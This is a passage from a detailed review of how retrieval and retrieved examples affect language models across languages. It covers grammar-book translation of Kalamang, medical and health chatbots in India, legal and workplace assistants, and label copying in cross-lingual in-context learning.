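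GPT-4o dates from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 may correctly translate many more of these titles without retrieval, so retrieval would help less on this benchmark. Lookup should stay useful longest for obscure names, provided someone has recorded them.

### Translating from one grammar book

For most languages, missing names are a much smaller problem than missing vocabulary and grammar. More than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar book, but few have the large collections of translated sentences that developers use to train translation systems. If a model could learn a language from a grammar book in its prompt, developers could extend machine translation to thousands more languages.

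Machine Translation from One Book (Tanzer et al., 2023) tests this idea on Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with almost no presence on the web. The model receives a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred sentence pairs, and has to translate between Kalamang and English. Models translated much better with the book than without it, and the test became known as an example of a model learning a language from its grammar.

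The Kalamang grammar book, however, also has over 1,000 example sentences with English translations, and the original test didn't separate their effect from that of the grammar explanations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) therefore split the book into two parts, one with the translated examples and word pairs and the other with everything else. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose prompt could hold the whole book, and tested it on 100 sentences. The scores are in chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

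| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The book's sentence pairs and 400 more | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

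The book's explanations without its examples gave about half of the whole book's improvement when translating into Kalamang and two-thirds when translating into English. But a word list one-ninth as long did better in both directions.

The explanations probably helped mainly because they mention Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues measured what share of the words in the test sentences appeared in each prompt, and found that it predicted the scores well. Prompts with explanations followed the same pattern as the others, and prompt length had no clear effect. On this account, the whole book did better than its examples alone for translation into Kalamang because it covers more vocabulary. When the researchers tidied the examples and added word-by-word glosses, the book's lead shrank from 3.6 points to 0.7.

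A prompt of only about 800 tokens, with a few examples chosen because they share words with the test sentence, scored even higher for translation into Kalamang, at 38.9. A small translation model fine-tuned for an hour on the book's sentence pairs scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English.

With only 100 short test sentences, small differences in these scores may be chance. The main result, a gap of 7 to 8 points between the examples and the explanations, is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance.

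Grammatical information did help a little with questions about grammar. When Aycock and colleagues kept the book's examples but replaced its explanations with a list of features, such as the language's word order, Gemini did slightly better at telling a correct Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one. It also labelled 46.1% of word parts correctly, compared with 45.4% with the examples alone and 40.1% with the whole book. The form of the explanations may be part of the problem, since the book was written for linguists rather than learners.

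Researchers still use the Kalamang test to evaluate new methods. *Cartridges* (2025) uses it to evaluate a way of compressing long texts for a model, and *SIEVE* (2026) uses it to evaluate a way of training a model's weights from written material. The version of the book in *SIEVE* has about 50,000 tokens, including a grammar table and many word translations, and comes with about 375 sentence pairs. A model could score well by using just the word translations and sentence pairs, so a good score wouldn't show that it had learned from the book's explanations.

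A grammar book may make translation worse when the model already has some ability in the language. Without any help, Gemini scored 26.6 when translating into Guarani, a major language of Paraguay. It scored 25.8 with the examples from a Guarani grammar book, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with only the explanations. In Nepali, in which Gemini was more proficient, none of these made much difference.

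*Back to School* (2024) tested similar materials on more languages, adding a word list where one existed, then sentence pairs, then a grammar book. The score fell in six of the eight languages below when the grammar book was added.

| Language | No material | Words and sentences | Grammar added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 14.3 | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| Dinka | 21.6 | 25.5 | 24.1 |
| Kachin | 22.7 | 25.6 | 23.5 |
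| Chokwe | 23.5 | 28.1 | 26.5 |
| Chuvash | 24.0 | 22.9 | 26.6 |
| Guarani | 43.9 | 42.8 | 42.5 |
| Dogri | 52.1 | 53.9 | 52.1 |
| Ilokano | 53.5 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

Gitksan, a language of western Canada, had the lowest starting score and gained the most, 11 points. Nearly all of that gain came before the grammar was added to the prompt. The grammar clearly helped only in Chuvash. In Guarani and Ilokano, the model did best without any material.

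## Does retrieval help with medical, legal and workplace questions in many languages?

Retrieval can help a great deal with medical questions, especially in languages a model knows poorly. In one test on medical exam questions, it raised performance in Basque and Kazakh to the level of English. The evidence for real health services, law and the workplace is much weaker, because studies rarely compare answers with and without retrieval in each language.

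### What is different about professional knowledge

Professional questions depend on exact terms, and a wrong drug name can harm a patient. But retrievers are poor at telling similar terms apart. In *MMed-Bench-IR*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested ten retrievers on terms from a large medical thesaurus. For terms with close clinical relatives, such as neighbouring codes in a disease classification, the best retriever ranked a correct synonym first 43.5% of the time, compared with 89.3% in an easier set without such relatives.

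The right answer can also depend on the country. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain et al., 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies in India. The researchers graded its answers with another model, Gemini Pro, which at first marked guidelines specific to India as incorrect. Gemini Pro agreed with experts more often once the researchers gave it the retrieved passages and told it to judge the answers against them instead of its own knowledge. A model answering from stored knowledge could make the same mistake, so retrieval should be most useful where local rules differ from the ones that dominate the model's training text.

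When a guideline changes, a hospital can replace the old version in the corpus without retraining the model. But official documents can disagree with each other. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot for Indian community health workers from government-approved documents. In a pilot, three of its nine wrong answers came from discrepancies in those documents, such as inconsistent doses. The team added doctor-verified answers and instructed the chatbot to prioritize recent updates.

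Finally, the best source is often in English, even when the user doesn't read English. In *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026) searched the web for help with medical exam questions. About 19% of the material they found in English came from PubMed, a database of medical research, and 11% from Wikipedia. In the other languages, each of these sources supplied less than 0.03%.

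### Health questions before retrieval

An early study, *Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023), measured how much worse GPT-3.5's health advice was in other languages than in English. The researchers gave the model 2,070 questions of the kind patients ask, in English and in translation, without retrieved text. GPT-3.5 then compared each answer with one from a medical expert or a trusted health website. The table combines the study's three sets of questions.

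| GPT-3.5's answer | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More comprehensive and appropriate than the reference | 89.7% | 79.8% | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| Contradicted the reference | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Questions about medicines were the most dangerous. GPT-3.5 contradicted the reference on 5 of 690 such questions in English and on 51 in Hindi.

Some of the difference may come from the grading. Medical experts who checked a sample agreed with about 95% of GPT-3.5's judgements in English and Spanish, but with 84% in Hindi and 78% in Chinese. Only one expert checked the Hindi sample. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models, so the study is better evidence that such a gap can exist than of how large it is today.

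### Medical exams with and without retrieval

The first controlled tests of retrieval on these gaps were disappointing. *MedExpQA* (2024) uses 125 questions from the exam that doctors in Spain take to enter specialist training. Each question describes a clinical case, offers up to five options, and is available in Spanish, English, French and Italian. The researchers tested four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and gave them up to 32 retrieved documents from PubMed, medical textbooks and other sources, nearly all in English.

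Retrieval seldom made a clear difference. One part of the paper reports five significant improvements in 64 comparisons of the same model with and without documents, while another part reports three. Results were better in English than in the other languages throughout.

The search seems to have been weaker than the models' ability to use evidence. After fine-tuning on similar questions, Mistral 7B answered 68.0% of the English questions correctly without documents and 75.2% with up to 32 retrieved documents. With an explanation written by a doctor, it reached 94.4%. These explanations often state which option is right, but the score was still 88.0% when the researchers hid those statements.

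Yeginbergen and colleagues tested nine newer models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, on the same 125 questions. They added Basque and Kazakh versions, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated and native speakers corrected. This time they had another model write ten short web search queries about each clinical case, rather than searching with the whole case. Each model then received ten documents. The table shows average accuracy over the nine models.

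| Documents in the prompt | English | Spanish | French | Italian | Basque | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 69.4% | 69.9% | 69.2% | 55.6% | 54.4% |
| English medical collections | 75.6% | 75.2% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| English web pages | 76.0% | 77.2% | 78.0% | 77.7% | 68.2% | 66.9% |
| Web pages in the question's language | 76.0% | 75.6% | 74.1% | 75.4% | 60.0% | 48.2% |
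| Half English, half the question's language | – | 76.2% | 76.4% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.7% |

(The paper prints an average of 40.4% for Kazakh web pages, but the nine scores it lists average 48.2%.)

Retrieval closed the gap between languages on this test. Without documents, Basque was 17 points behind English. English web pages cut the gap to 8 points, and mixed pages removed it. Kazakh went from 18 points behind to less than half a point. Retrieval removed 46% of the errors in Basque and 12% in English, so Basque gained more on every measure.

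Mixing English pages with Basque or Kazakh ones worked surprisingly well, given that Google returned nothing for 55% of the Basque queries and 31% of the Kazakh ones. Pages in Kazakh alone even made the models worse on average. Yet replacing some of the English pages with local ones added 8 to 9 points in both languages, and a second search engine gave a similar pattern. Perhaps the English pages supplied the medical facts, and terms in the local pages helped the models connect those facts to the question.

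Retrieval also helped a large model in Basque, where Qwen2.5-72B rose from 53.6% to 81.6% with mixed pages, while its English score fell from 84.0% to 82.4% with English pages. Yeginbergen and colleagues conclude that retrieval lowers the accuracy of models with 70 billion or more parameters by 2.4% on average, but their table doesn't support this for web search. With English pages, the average over six languages rose from 77.1% to 78.8% for the larger Llama model and from 72.9% to 77.1% for Qwen2.5-72B.

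Each of the 125 questions is worth 0.8 points, so differences of a few points may be chance. The researchers report p-values below 0.001 for every comparison with the models' unaided scores, but these can't come from a test of the gains, because some of those scores didn't change at all. The 20-point rises in Basque and Kazakh are much less likely to be chance.

A larger concern is that the exam may not resemble real use. The exam and the doctors' explanations are public, so a web search may sometimes have found the exam's own answer. The cases are detailed and carefully written, and most of the questions concern medicine that is the same everywhere, whereas a patient in Kazakhstan may ask a vague question whose answer depends on which drugs are available there.

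### Finding English evidence from another language

A hospital that wants to search its own documents can't rely on Google and has to choose a retriever. The choice matters far more for some languages than for others. In another part of *MMed-Bench-IR*, the researchers machine-translated 340 English biomedical questions into five languages and searched 80,049 English passages.

They scored each search with a measure called nDCG@10, which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the list. If rel(i) is 1 when the passage in position i is relevant and 0 when it isn't, then

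DCG = rel(1)/log₂(2) + rel(2)/log₂(3) + … + rel(10)/log₂(11)

and nDCG is this sum divided by the highest value it could have for that question. A perfect list scores 1.

| Retriever | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.518 | 0.082 | 0.110 | 0.036 | 0.063 |
| SapBERT (biomedical) | 0.818 | 0.452 | 0.113 | 0.095 | 0.056 |
| BGE-M3 (multilingual) | 0.855 | 0.836 | 0.798 | 0.620 | 0.679 |
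| BGE-M3 with a reranker | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.860 | 0.715 | 0.772 |

SapBERT, a model trained mainly on English medical terms, finds almost nothing in Japanese, but a hospital that tested it only in English could reasonably choose it. A general multilingual retriever did slightly better than SapBERT in English and much better in the other languages. Adding a reranker narrowed the gap between the best and worst languages from 0.24 to 0.18.

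Part of the remaining gap comes from unfaithful translations of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 checked a sample and judged 80% of the Japanese translations and 78% of the Chinese ones faithful, compared with all of the Spanish ones. Lee and colleagues also trained BGE-M3 further on medical text in six languages, but this barely changed the gap. They didn't test whether better retrieval led to better answers.

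### Two health services in India

ASHABot serves ASHAs, the nearly one million community health workers who visit homes in India and start with three to four weeks of training. A worker sends a question in Hindi on WhatsApp, by text or voice. The system searches the workers' training manuals and other guidelines, then gives GPT-4 the relevant passages along with the question in both Hindi and English. If the passages don't contain an answer, the chatbot replies that it has no answer and forwards the question to several of the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs.

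Khushi Baby, a health charity in Rajasthan, collected 197 questions that ASHAs often ask. The chatbot failed to answer 76 of them, mostly because the manuals didn't cover the subject, so the team added documents to the corpus and tried again.

In a pilot with 374 questions, field workers judged 273 answers accurate and complete, 17 accurate but incomplete, and 9 wrong. The chatbot answered the other 75 with "I don't know", mainly because translation or speech recognition errors garbled the question, so it could not use the knowledge in its corpus. For example, the translation system turned "ASHA" into "hope", its meaning in Hindi, and the speech system transcribed the injectable contraceptive Antara as "Anna".

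Two doctors later reviewed samples of 63 and 100 of the chatbot's answers and rated their accuracy at 94% and 85%. An automated comparison found 88% agreement with answers written by doctors, 94% with those by community health officers and 96% with those by nurse-midwives. Agreement was lowest with doctors, who had the most training, which suggests caution about the higher figures.

Twenty ASHAs could use the service over a 107-day trial. They sent 1,761 messages, although one worker sent 555 of them and two sent none. When the chatbot asked whether an answer was helpful, 96% of the replies were "yes". But ASHAs ask the chatbot questions because they don't know the answers, so they may find wrong advice helpful too. One ASHA had given two babies each other's vaccines by mistake. The chatbot told her that the babies could have the missed vaccines the following month, and she said that otherwise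 she would have gone back to their homes repeatedly to check on them. Her relief shows that she trusted the advice, but doesn't show whether it was safe.

Human help was too slow to be much of a safeguard. The nurse-midwives agreed on answers to only 19 of the 264 medical questions the chatbot couldn't answer, and these answers took an average of 59 hours to arrive. By then, the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere.

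Ramjee and colleagues did not test a version without retrieval, and they offered the service only in Hindi. Their accuracy results are encouraging, but they can't show how much of the accuracy came from the retrieved documents or whether the service narrowed the gap between Hindi and English speakers.

The evaluation of MATRI isolates the effect of retrieval. MATRI answers questions in English, Hindi and Assamese from a collection of guidelines for Indian mothers and babies. Before answering, it checks for danger signs, such as heavy bleeding, and if it finds any, it sends a message that experts wrote in advance. It also checks its answer for danger signs.

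Jha and colleagues ran 781 real questions through four versions of the system, all using GPT-4-Turbo. Gemini Pro graded the answers from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Version | Correctness | Completeness | Flagging emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 1.52 | 1.63 | 1.20 |
| No retrieval, with safety checks | 1.46 | 1.67 | 1.14 |
| Retrieval | 1.57 | 1.71 | 1.22 |
| Retrieval, with safety checks | 1.39 | 1.74 | 1.12 |

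Retrieval alone made the answers slightly less correct, probably because the passages often lacked the necessary information. This setup scored only 2.05 on a separate scale for whether the passages contained that information.

The version with both retrieval and safety checks gave the most correct answers. The prewritten messages can't explain most of its improvement over retrieval alone, because experts found only 17 of them among the 781 answers. Moving all 17 from the worst score to the best would have improved the average by only 0.04, but the average improved by 0.18. Something else must have differed between the two versions, so the result is weak evidence for how retrieval and safety checks work together.

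The safety checks worked somewhat less well in Hindi and Assamese than in English. On 150 test questions in each language, they caught 91% of the English cases that needed care, 89% of the Hindi ones and 86% of the Assamese ones. Among the 45 most urgent cases in each language, they missed none in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. Jha and colleagues don't break down the comparison of answers by language, so it doesn't show whether retrieval narrowed the gap.

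MATRI has also had a much larger trial than ASHABot. From February 2026, the operators randomly assigned about 30,000 new users to MATRI or to an older system that matched each question to a known type. Within two weeks, 21.4% of MATRI users had sent at least one real message, compared with 20.2% of those using the older system. MATRI users sent an average of 1.14 messages each, compared with 0.73 for the other group.

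Because the assignment was random, MATRI very probably caused the extra messages. But the older system differed from MATRI in many ways besides retrieval. Some users may also have written again because the first answer didn't help. The researchers say the trial doesn't show an improvement in knowledge, behaviour or health.

### Why the medical results may not apply to law

An English source may be worse than none for a legal question, because laws differ between countries. If a Basque speaker in Bilbao asks how much notice a landlord must give, a model that reads a page about Massachusetts may confidently give an answer that is wrong in Spain. An English page can still help the same person with a medical question such as how to treat a heart attack, since the treatment is much the same in Bilbao and Boston.

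The user's country also matters, separately from the language. Spanish is an official language in about 20 countries with different laws, while Switzerland publishes the same federal laws in German, French and Italian. A retriever that ranks documents by meaning could easily give a user in Chile a Mexican statute, since the two countries' laws on a subject may use nearly the same words. Filtering the corpus by country would prevent this, but only if the system has the user's location.

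The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared web results and found that pages in the user's own language did better than English ones. But only some of their questions were about local rules, such as taxes, and they measured whether the search results were sufficient, not whether a model then answered correctly.

Neither the medical exams nor Liu and colleagues' comparison shows whether retrieval narrows the gap between languages in law. Testing this would require asking a model the same questions about one country's law in several languages, with and without the relevant statutes in the prompt.

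### A company assistant in Pakistan

Qin and colleagues' survey cites five works on cultural and professional knowledge, one of which covers a workplace system. *Enhancing Multilingual Information Retrieval in Mixed Human Resources Environments* (Ahmad, 2024) describes an assistant at Interloop, a Pakistani hosiery manufacturer with about 30,000 employees. Most of the employees speak mainly Punjabi, and some can't read. The assistant's corpus contains about 200 documents on personnel rules and quality control.

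An employee can ask a question by voice on WhatsApp. A speech model turns it into English text, GPT-4 answers it using the documents, and the system translates the answer back. The system recognizes Punjabi but produces speech only in English and Urdu, which means many workers can ask in their first language but can't hear the answer in it.

The assistant was popular, with about 1,150 conversations a day, 59% of them in languages other than English. Ahmad also reports that the number of questions reaching the personnel department fell by 30% each month. This is the closest the study comes to measuring an effect, but it is weak evidence because there is no comparison group and the paper doesn't give the number of questions before or after. Employees might also have asked staff fewer questions even if the assistant had given them wrong answers.

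The accuracy figures are also weak evidence. GPT-4 answered 85% of 1,000 test questions correctly, the best of five models. The questions covered several languages, but the study doesn't give a score for each language or test the models without the documents. It shows that a company can build such a service and that people will use it, but it can't support the survey's claim because it doesn't measure whether retrieval improved the answers or narrowed a gap.

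### Training a retriever on a company's own data

Companies often use internal names that a general retriever wasn't trained on. *Multi-task retriever fine-tuning for domain-specific and efficient RAG* (Bechard and Marquez Ayala, 2025) addresses this problem at ServiceNow, a business software company. The company's customers describe a task in ordinary words, such as finding incidents that nobody is working on, and a language model builds a program to do it. The retriever has to match the request to names like "look_up_records" so that the model can use the right components.

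The researchers fine-tuned mGTE, a small multilingual retriever, on 172,658 pairs of texts and matching items, all in English. They then machine-translated their development questions into five languages. The scores below are the share of correct steps that appeared in the first 15 results.

| | German | Spanish | French | Japanese | Hebrew | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
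| After fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

English training helped in four of the five languages but made results in Hebrew worse. Bechard and Marquez Ayala compare the average of 0.64 with 0.90 in English, but that English score comes from different questions. On the questions they translated, the fine-tuned retriever scored 0.86 in English, so the gap was 22 points rather than 26.

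Fine-tuning probably widened this gap. On the separate English questions, it raised the score for finding steps from 0.72 to 0.90, three times the average gain in the other languages. But the gains for finding the right database table were almost equal, at 27 points in English and 28 in the other languages. These comparisons are rough because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

The study tests only the search, not the programs that the language model would build from the results. Still, if the retriever fails to find a step, the model can't use that step's name unless it guesses it. The researchers suggest adding some examples in other languages to the training data, which would directly test whether the English-only training causes the problem.

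## Do retrieved examples improve performance across languages?

Retrieved examples can raise a model's scores in many languages, but the gain often comes from copying. When the task is to sort texts into categories, the most similar example usually has the right label, so a weak model can do well by repeating it. Strong chat models gain little on such tasks but more when translating into a language they handle poorly, because the examples supply words.

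### From a sentence to a prompt

Retrieving examples works like retrieving passages, except that the collection consists of labelled examples, usually in English because few other languages have much labelled data. The program puts the k examples most similar to the new input in the prompt with their labels, followed by the new input, and the language model predicts its label.

*Cross-Lingual Retrieval Augmented Prompt for Low-Resource Languages* (Nie, Liang and colleagues, 2022) describes PARC, an early version of this approach. One case in the paper is a product review in Burmese (labelled Telugu in the paper), whose writer had used the product for several loads of laundry and found it gentle on fabric and skin. The model, mBERT, has only 178 million parameters and fills in blanks rather than writing text. Given the review followed by "All in all, it was" and a blank, it chose "terrible"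 over "great", the only other option.

The retriever then searched English Amazon reviews. The closest match was a complaint that something furry was hard to wash, although the dataset labels it positive. The next two were praise for thick towels, also labelled positive, and a complaint about a smell of mould. The program completed each review with the word for its label, so the towel review ended "All in all, it was great." It then put the completed reviews in front of the Burmese review and its blank.

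mBERT still predicted "terrible" when given only the closest example, but predicted "great" when given three. PARC runs the model once for each example and adds up the probabilities of each word, which worked better than putting all the examples in one long prompt.

The retriever had matched the subject, laundry, rather than the writer's opinion. Similarity search generally has this weakness when used to judge opinions, because people praise and criticise the same things in much the same words.

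### English examples for ten languages

Nie and colleagues tested PARC on three tasks in ten low-resource languages, including Swahili, Tamil and Burmese. The tasks were to judge whether a review is positive, to sort news into four topics, and to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the labelled condition, each English example came with its correct label. In the unlabelled condition, mBERT first labelled the English example itself. The table shows average accuracy with one example.

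| Prompt | Reviews | News topics | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 53.8% | 36.3% | 33.1% |
| Random example | 48.2% | 25.6% | 32.4% |
| Retrieved example, model's own label | 58.4% | 46.7% | 33.5% |
| Retrieved example, correct label | 68.9% | 67.6% | 35.8% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% |

Retrieval also narrowed the accuracy gap between English and the other languages. In news topic classification, a labelled example raised accuracy from 52.5% to 74.9% in English and from 36.3% to 67.6% in the other languages, reducing the gap from 16 points to 7. Unlabelled examples narrowed the gap by as much, because they hardly improved accuracy in English. The model classified English news more accurately than Javanese news, and a retrieved English article let it apply that ability to a Javanese one without outside labels.

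The test results may overstate how well the method works. Google Translate produced the test sentences from English, and text translated from English is probably easier to match with English examples than text originally written in Javanese.

### Copying the label

Suppose a model ignores the new input and copies the label of the example in front of it. It will be right whenever the example happens to have the right label. If it copies in a share c of cases and otherwise relies on its own ability, then

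accuracy = c × s + (1 − c) × A0

where s is the share of examples with the right label and A0 is the model's accuracy without examples. A better retriever raises s, and accuracy rises with it, although the model has learned nothing about the language or the subject.

The formula also predicts accuracy with random examples. The news task has four equally common topics, so a random example has the right label a quarter of the time, and a model that always copied the label would score 25%. In PARC, random examples lowered accuracy on news from 36.3% to 25.6%, and scores on the other two tasks were also close to guessing. This doesn't prove that the model was copying, because it might score the same if the random example merely disrupted its predictions.

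Other results from Nie and colleagues suggest the same. Across four prompt wordings for the review task in Telugu, accuracy ranged from 50% to 54% without examples but was 82% under every wording with labelled examples. A stronger retriever, LaBSE, raised accuracy on news from 67.6% to 80.0% with labelled examples but lowered it slightly with unlabelled ones. PARC also worked in nine languages missing from mBERT's training text, including Hawaiian and Samoan. One labelled example raised average accuracy on news in these languages from 30.8% to 58.1%, though a model can copy a label without knowing the language.

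However, copying can't fully explain the results. A model that only copied would have scored the same after the researchers kept the retriever and replaced mBERT with the more powerful XLM-R, but labelled accuracy on news rose from 67.6% to 76.0%.

Lin, Martins and Schütze (2024) ran a more direct test in *XAMPLER*, training a retriever specifically to choose examples. They started with 701 English sentences, each labelled with one of seven topics. For each sentence, a general retriever found the ten most similar others. MaLA500, a 10-billion-parameter model that covers 534 languages, then tried to label the sentence ten times, each time with a different one of the ten as its only example. An example counted as helpful if the model chose the correct label and unhelpful if it did not.

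The researchers trained a small multilingual model, Glot500, to make a sentence's embedding more similar to those of helpful examples than to those of unhelpful ones. Training took an hour and a half on one old graphics card. All the training data was in English, but because Glot500 already covered many languages, the retriever could find English examples for sentences in 176 languages.

MaLA500 received seven examples with each test sentence. In one setting, these were the seven closest to the test sentence. In the other, the program took the closest example for each topic, so every topic appeared once. The table shows average accuracy.

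| How the program chose examples | Any topics | One per topic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 61.7% | 65.2% |
| SBERT, a general retriever | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Multilingual E5, a stronger one | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| XAMPLER | 75.9% | 70.2% |

XAMPLER beat random examples by 14 points when the examples could be on any topic, but by only 5 when each topic appeared once. With one example per topic, the model can't infer the answer from whichever label is most common in the prompt.

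Lin and colleagues also tested their retriever without the language model, giving each sentence the most common label among its retrieved examples. These labels were correct 72.9% of the time, which achieved nearly four-fifths of the full method's improvement over random examples. MaLA500 therefore added something, but most of the improvement could be obtained from the retriever and the English labels alone.

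The results were different on news articles in 16 African languages. XAMPLER beat random examples by only 1.5 points when those examples could come from any topic, and by 2.7 points when they included one per topic, so topic coverage doesn't explain its advantage.

A question in *Multilingual Few-Shot Learning via Language Model Retrieval* (Winata, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows why copying the label of a retrieved example works. The task is to classify what kind of answer a question calls for. For "What continent is Argentina on?", the closest example is "What continent is Bolivia on?", which is labelled "location". The model can copy that label and be right without knowing anything about Argentina.

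Winata and colleagues compared prompts using examples nearest to the question, random examples and the farthest examples on five datasets, with questions in English, French, German and Spanish. Each prompt had the same number of examples for each label, so the model couldn't answer by picking the most frequent label, though it could still copy the label of the closest example. The nearest examples worked best on every dataset except one of film reviews, where the farthest worked better. Taking a vote among the labels of the nearest examples also worked poorly on that dataset, because similar reviews often had different labels.

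A label copied from a retrieved example is still useful to someone who only wants to sort news by topic. But a vote among the retrieved labels takes far less compute than running a large model, and if it does nearly as well, the gain from retrieval isn't evidence that the model has become better at the language.

### Answers that a model can't simply copy

*XRICL* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies the writing of database queries, which differ for almost every question, unlike labels chosen from a few words. A user asks a question in Chinese, Vietnamese, Farsi or Hindi about an English database, and the model has to write the query in SQL, the standard database language. The examples are English questions with their correct queries.

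The system retrieves 16 examples and a reranker keeps the best eight. To train the retriever, the researchers measured how much each example helped Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. If p(z) is the probability that Codex gives to the correct query when its prompt contains example z, then the example's weight is

w(z) = exp(p(z)) / (exp(p(z₁)) + … + exp(p(zₙ)))

where z₁ to zₙ are the retrieved examples. Training adjusts the retriever until its own scores, turned into shares in the same way, match these weights. An example thus ranks highly because it makes the right query more likely, even if its question is about another subject.

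The prompt also contains one example, fixed for each language, that shows a question followed by its English translation. This leads Codex to translate the user's question before writing the query. The table shows how often the final query returned the right results on test databases. mT5 is a smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on the English examples.

| System | Chinese | Vietnamese | Farsi | Hindi |
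|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned mT5, no examples | 48.4% | 40.1% | 39.5% | 39.7% |
| Codex, general retriever | 46.8% | 33.4% | 31.1% | 23.7% |
| Codex, trained retriever and reranker | 55.3% | 41.9% | 40.6% | 28.2% |
| The same with the translation example | 55.7% | 43.6% | 45.1% | 32.4% |

Better retrieval raised scores by 5 to 10 points. The fixed translation example added another 4 points in Farsi and Hindi but almost nothing in Chinese, perhaps because Codex already understood Chinese questions well. The gap between Chinese and Hindi stayed at 23 points because the whole system improved both about equally. Shi and colleagues suspect that Codex had seen too little Hindi in training.

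On a harder set of real databases, the full system averaged 22.5% in Chinese, Farsi and Hindi, compared with 8.5% for mT5. The experiments did not test randomly chosen examples, so they show that a better retriever improves on a worse one, but not whether retrieval improves on random selection.

The model can copy the structure of a query from the examples here. When the researchers used the correct answer, which would not be available in practice, to select only examples whose queries had the same structure, accuracy in Chinese rose from 55.7% to 57.6%. Choosing among those examples by how much they helped Codex raised accuracy to 62.2%, so the researchers' retriever was still missing better examples.

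Retrieved English examples can sharply lower performance when the answer is free text in another language. *From Classification to Generation* (Li, Nie and Liang, 2023) applied PARC's approach to models that generate text, including a 3-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ. On a measure of word overlap with a human summary, BLOOMZ's summaries of Bangla news scored 22.4 without examples and 6.6 with one retrieved English article and its summary. Using the first 64 tokens of the Bangla article as the summary scored 18.2. On questions about a given passage, the share of exactly right answers fell from 38.7% to 15.9% in Romanian and from 15.3% to 8.1% in Greek.

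Li and colleagues suggest that English prompts push the model towards answering in English. Their one printed example is evidence against this. When asked in Romanian how many balls a player intercepted, the model answered "patru" with retrieved examples and "four" without them. The extra text may instead have distracted a small model.

Retrieved examples raised the reported classification scores, but partly because of how the answers were scored. On Bangla sentiment, BLOOMZ's F1 score, averaged over the categories, rose from 0.34 to 0.44 with retrieved examples, while its accuracy stayed at about 61%. The task has three categories, but the 0.34 is consistent with an average over four, the fourth probably being answers outside the permitted list. Averaged over the three real categories, the score without examples is 0.45. The examples may have taught the model to answer from the list, but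 they didn't make it better at recognising sentiment.

Copying also happens when models write longer text. *LMCap* (2023) describes a system that captions images in several languages by prompting a language model with captions retrieved from similar images. The model sometimes repeated a retrieved caption word for word, and wrong captions caused errors. On one test set, translating the nearest English caption worked better than the full system in every language but English. Prompting the model did help on captions that people had written in each language.

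### Connecting the languages

When the examples are in English, their labels are "good" and "bad", but the model has to answer a Spanish question with "bueno" or "malo". Tanwar, Borthakur and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual LLMs are Better Cross-lingual In-context Learners with Alignment*, address this by adding a sentence after the examples saying that in Spanish "bad" means "malo" and "good" means "bueno". They tested XGLM, a multilingual model with 7.5 billion parameters, on Amazon reviews in six languages, always with examples in a different language from the review.

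The scores below are F1, averaged over the two labels and over the languages of the examples. A system that always gave the same answer would score 0.33.

| Prompt | Spanish | French | Japanese | Chinese | German | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Similar examples | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Random examples and the statement | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
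| Similar examples and the statement | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

Adding one sentence about the labels, the same for every review in a language, improved performance as much on average as retrieving similar examples. Using both improved it further, except in Chinese, where the sentence about the labels made the model give nearly the same answer every time, and in German, where nothing worked well.

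The statement's meaning accounts for only part of its benefit. When Tanwar and colleagues gave the labels of an unrelated third language instead, the average gain was about half as large. Even an incorrect statement gave about a fifth of the gain. Perhaps any such statement makes the change of language less abrupt.

These languages all have plenty of text online. Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and Fung (2024), in *LLMs Are Few-Shot In-Context Low-Resource Language Learners*, tried the same idea on the same model with 25 low-resource languages of Africa, Indonesia and the Americas, as well as seven larger ones. The label statement made results worse in 88% of their experiments, typically by about 20%. Leaving the labels in English often worked best.

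The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Tanwar and colleagues also tried keeping the labels in the language of the examples. This lowered the average score but raised the scores for Chinese and German, the two languages in which the label statement failed. A label statement probably works when the model already handles the label words in the new language well, which is unlikely for many African languages.

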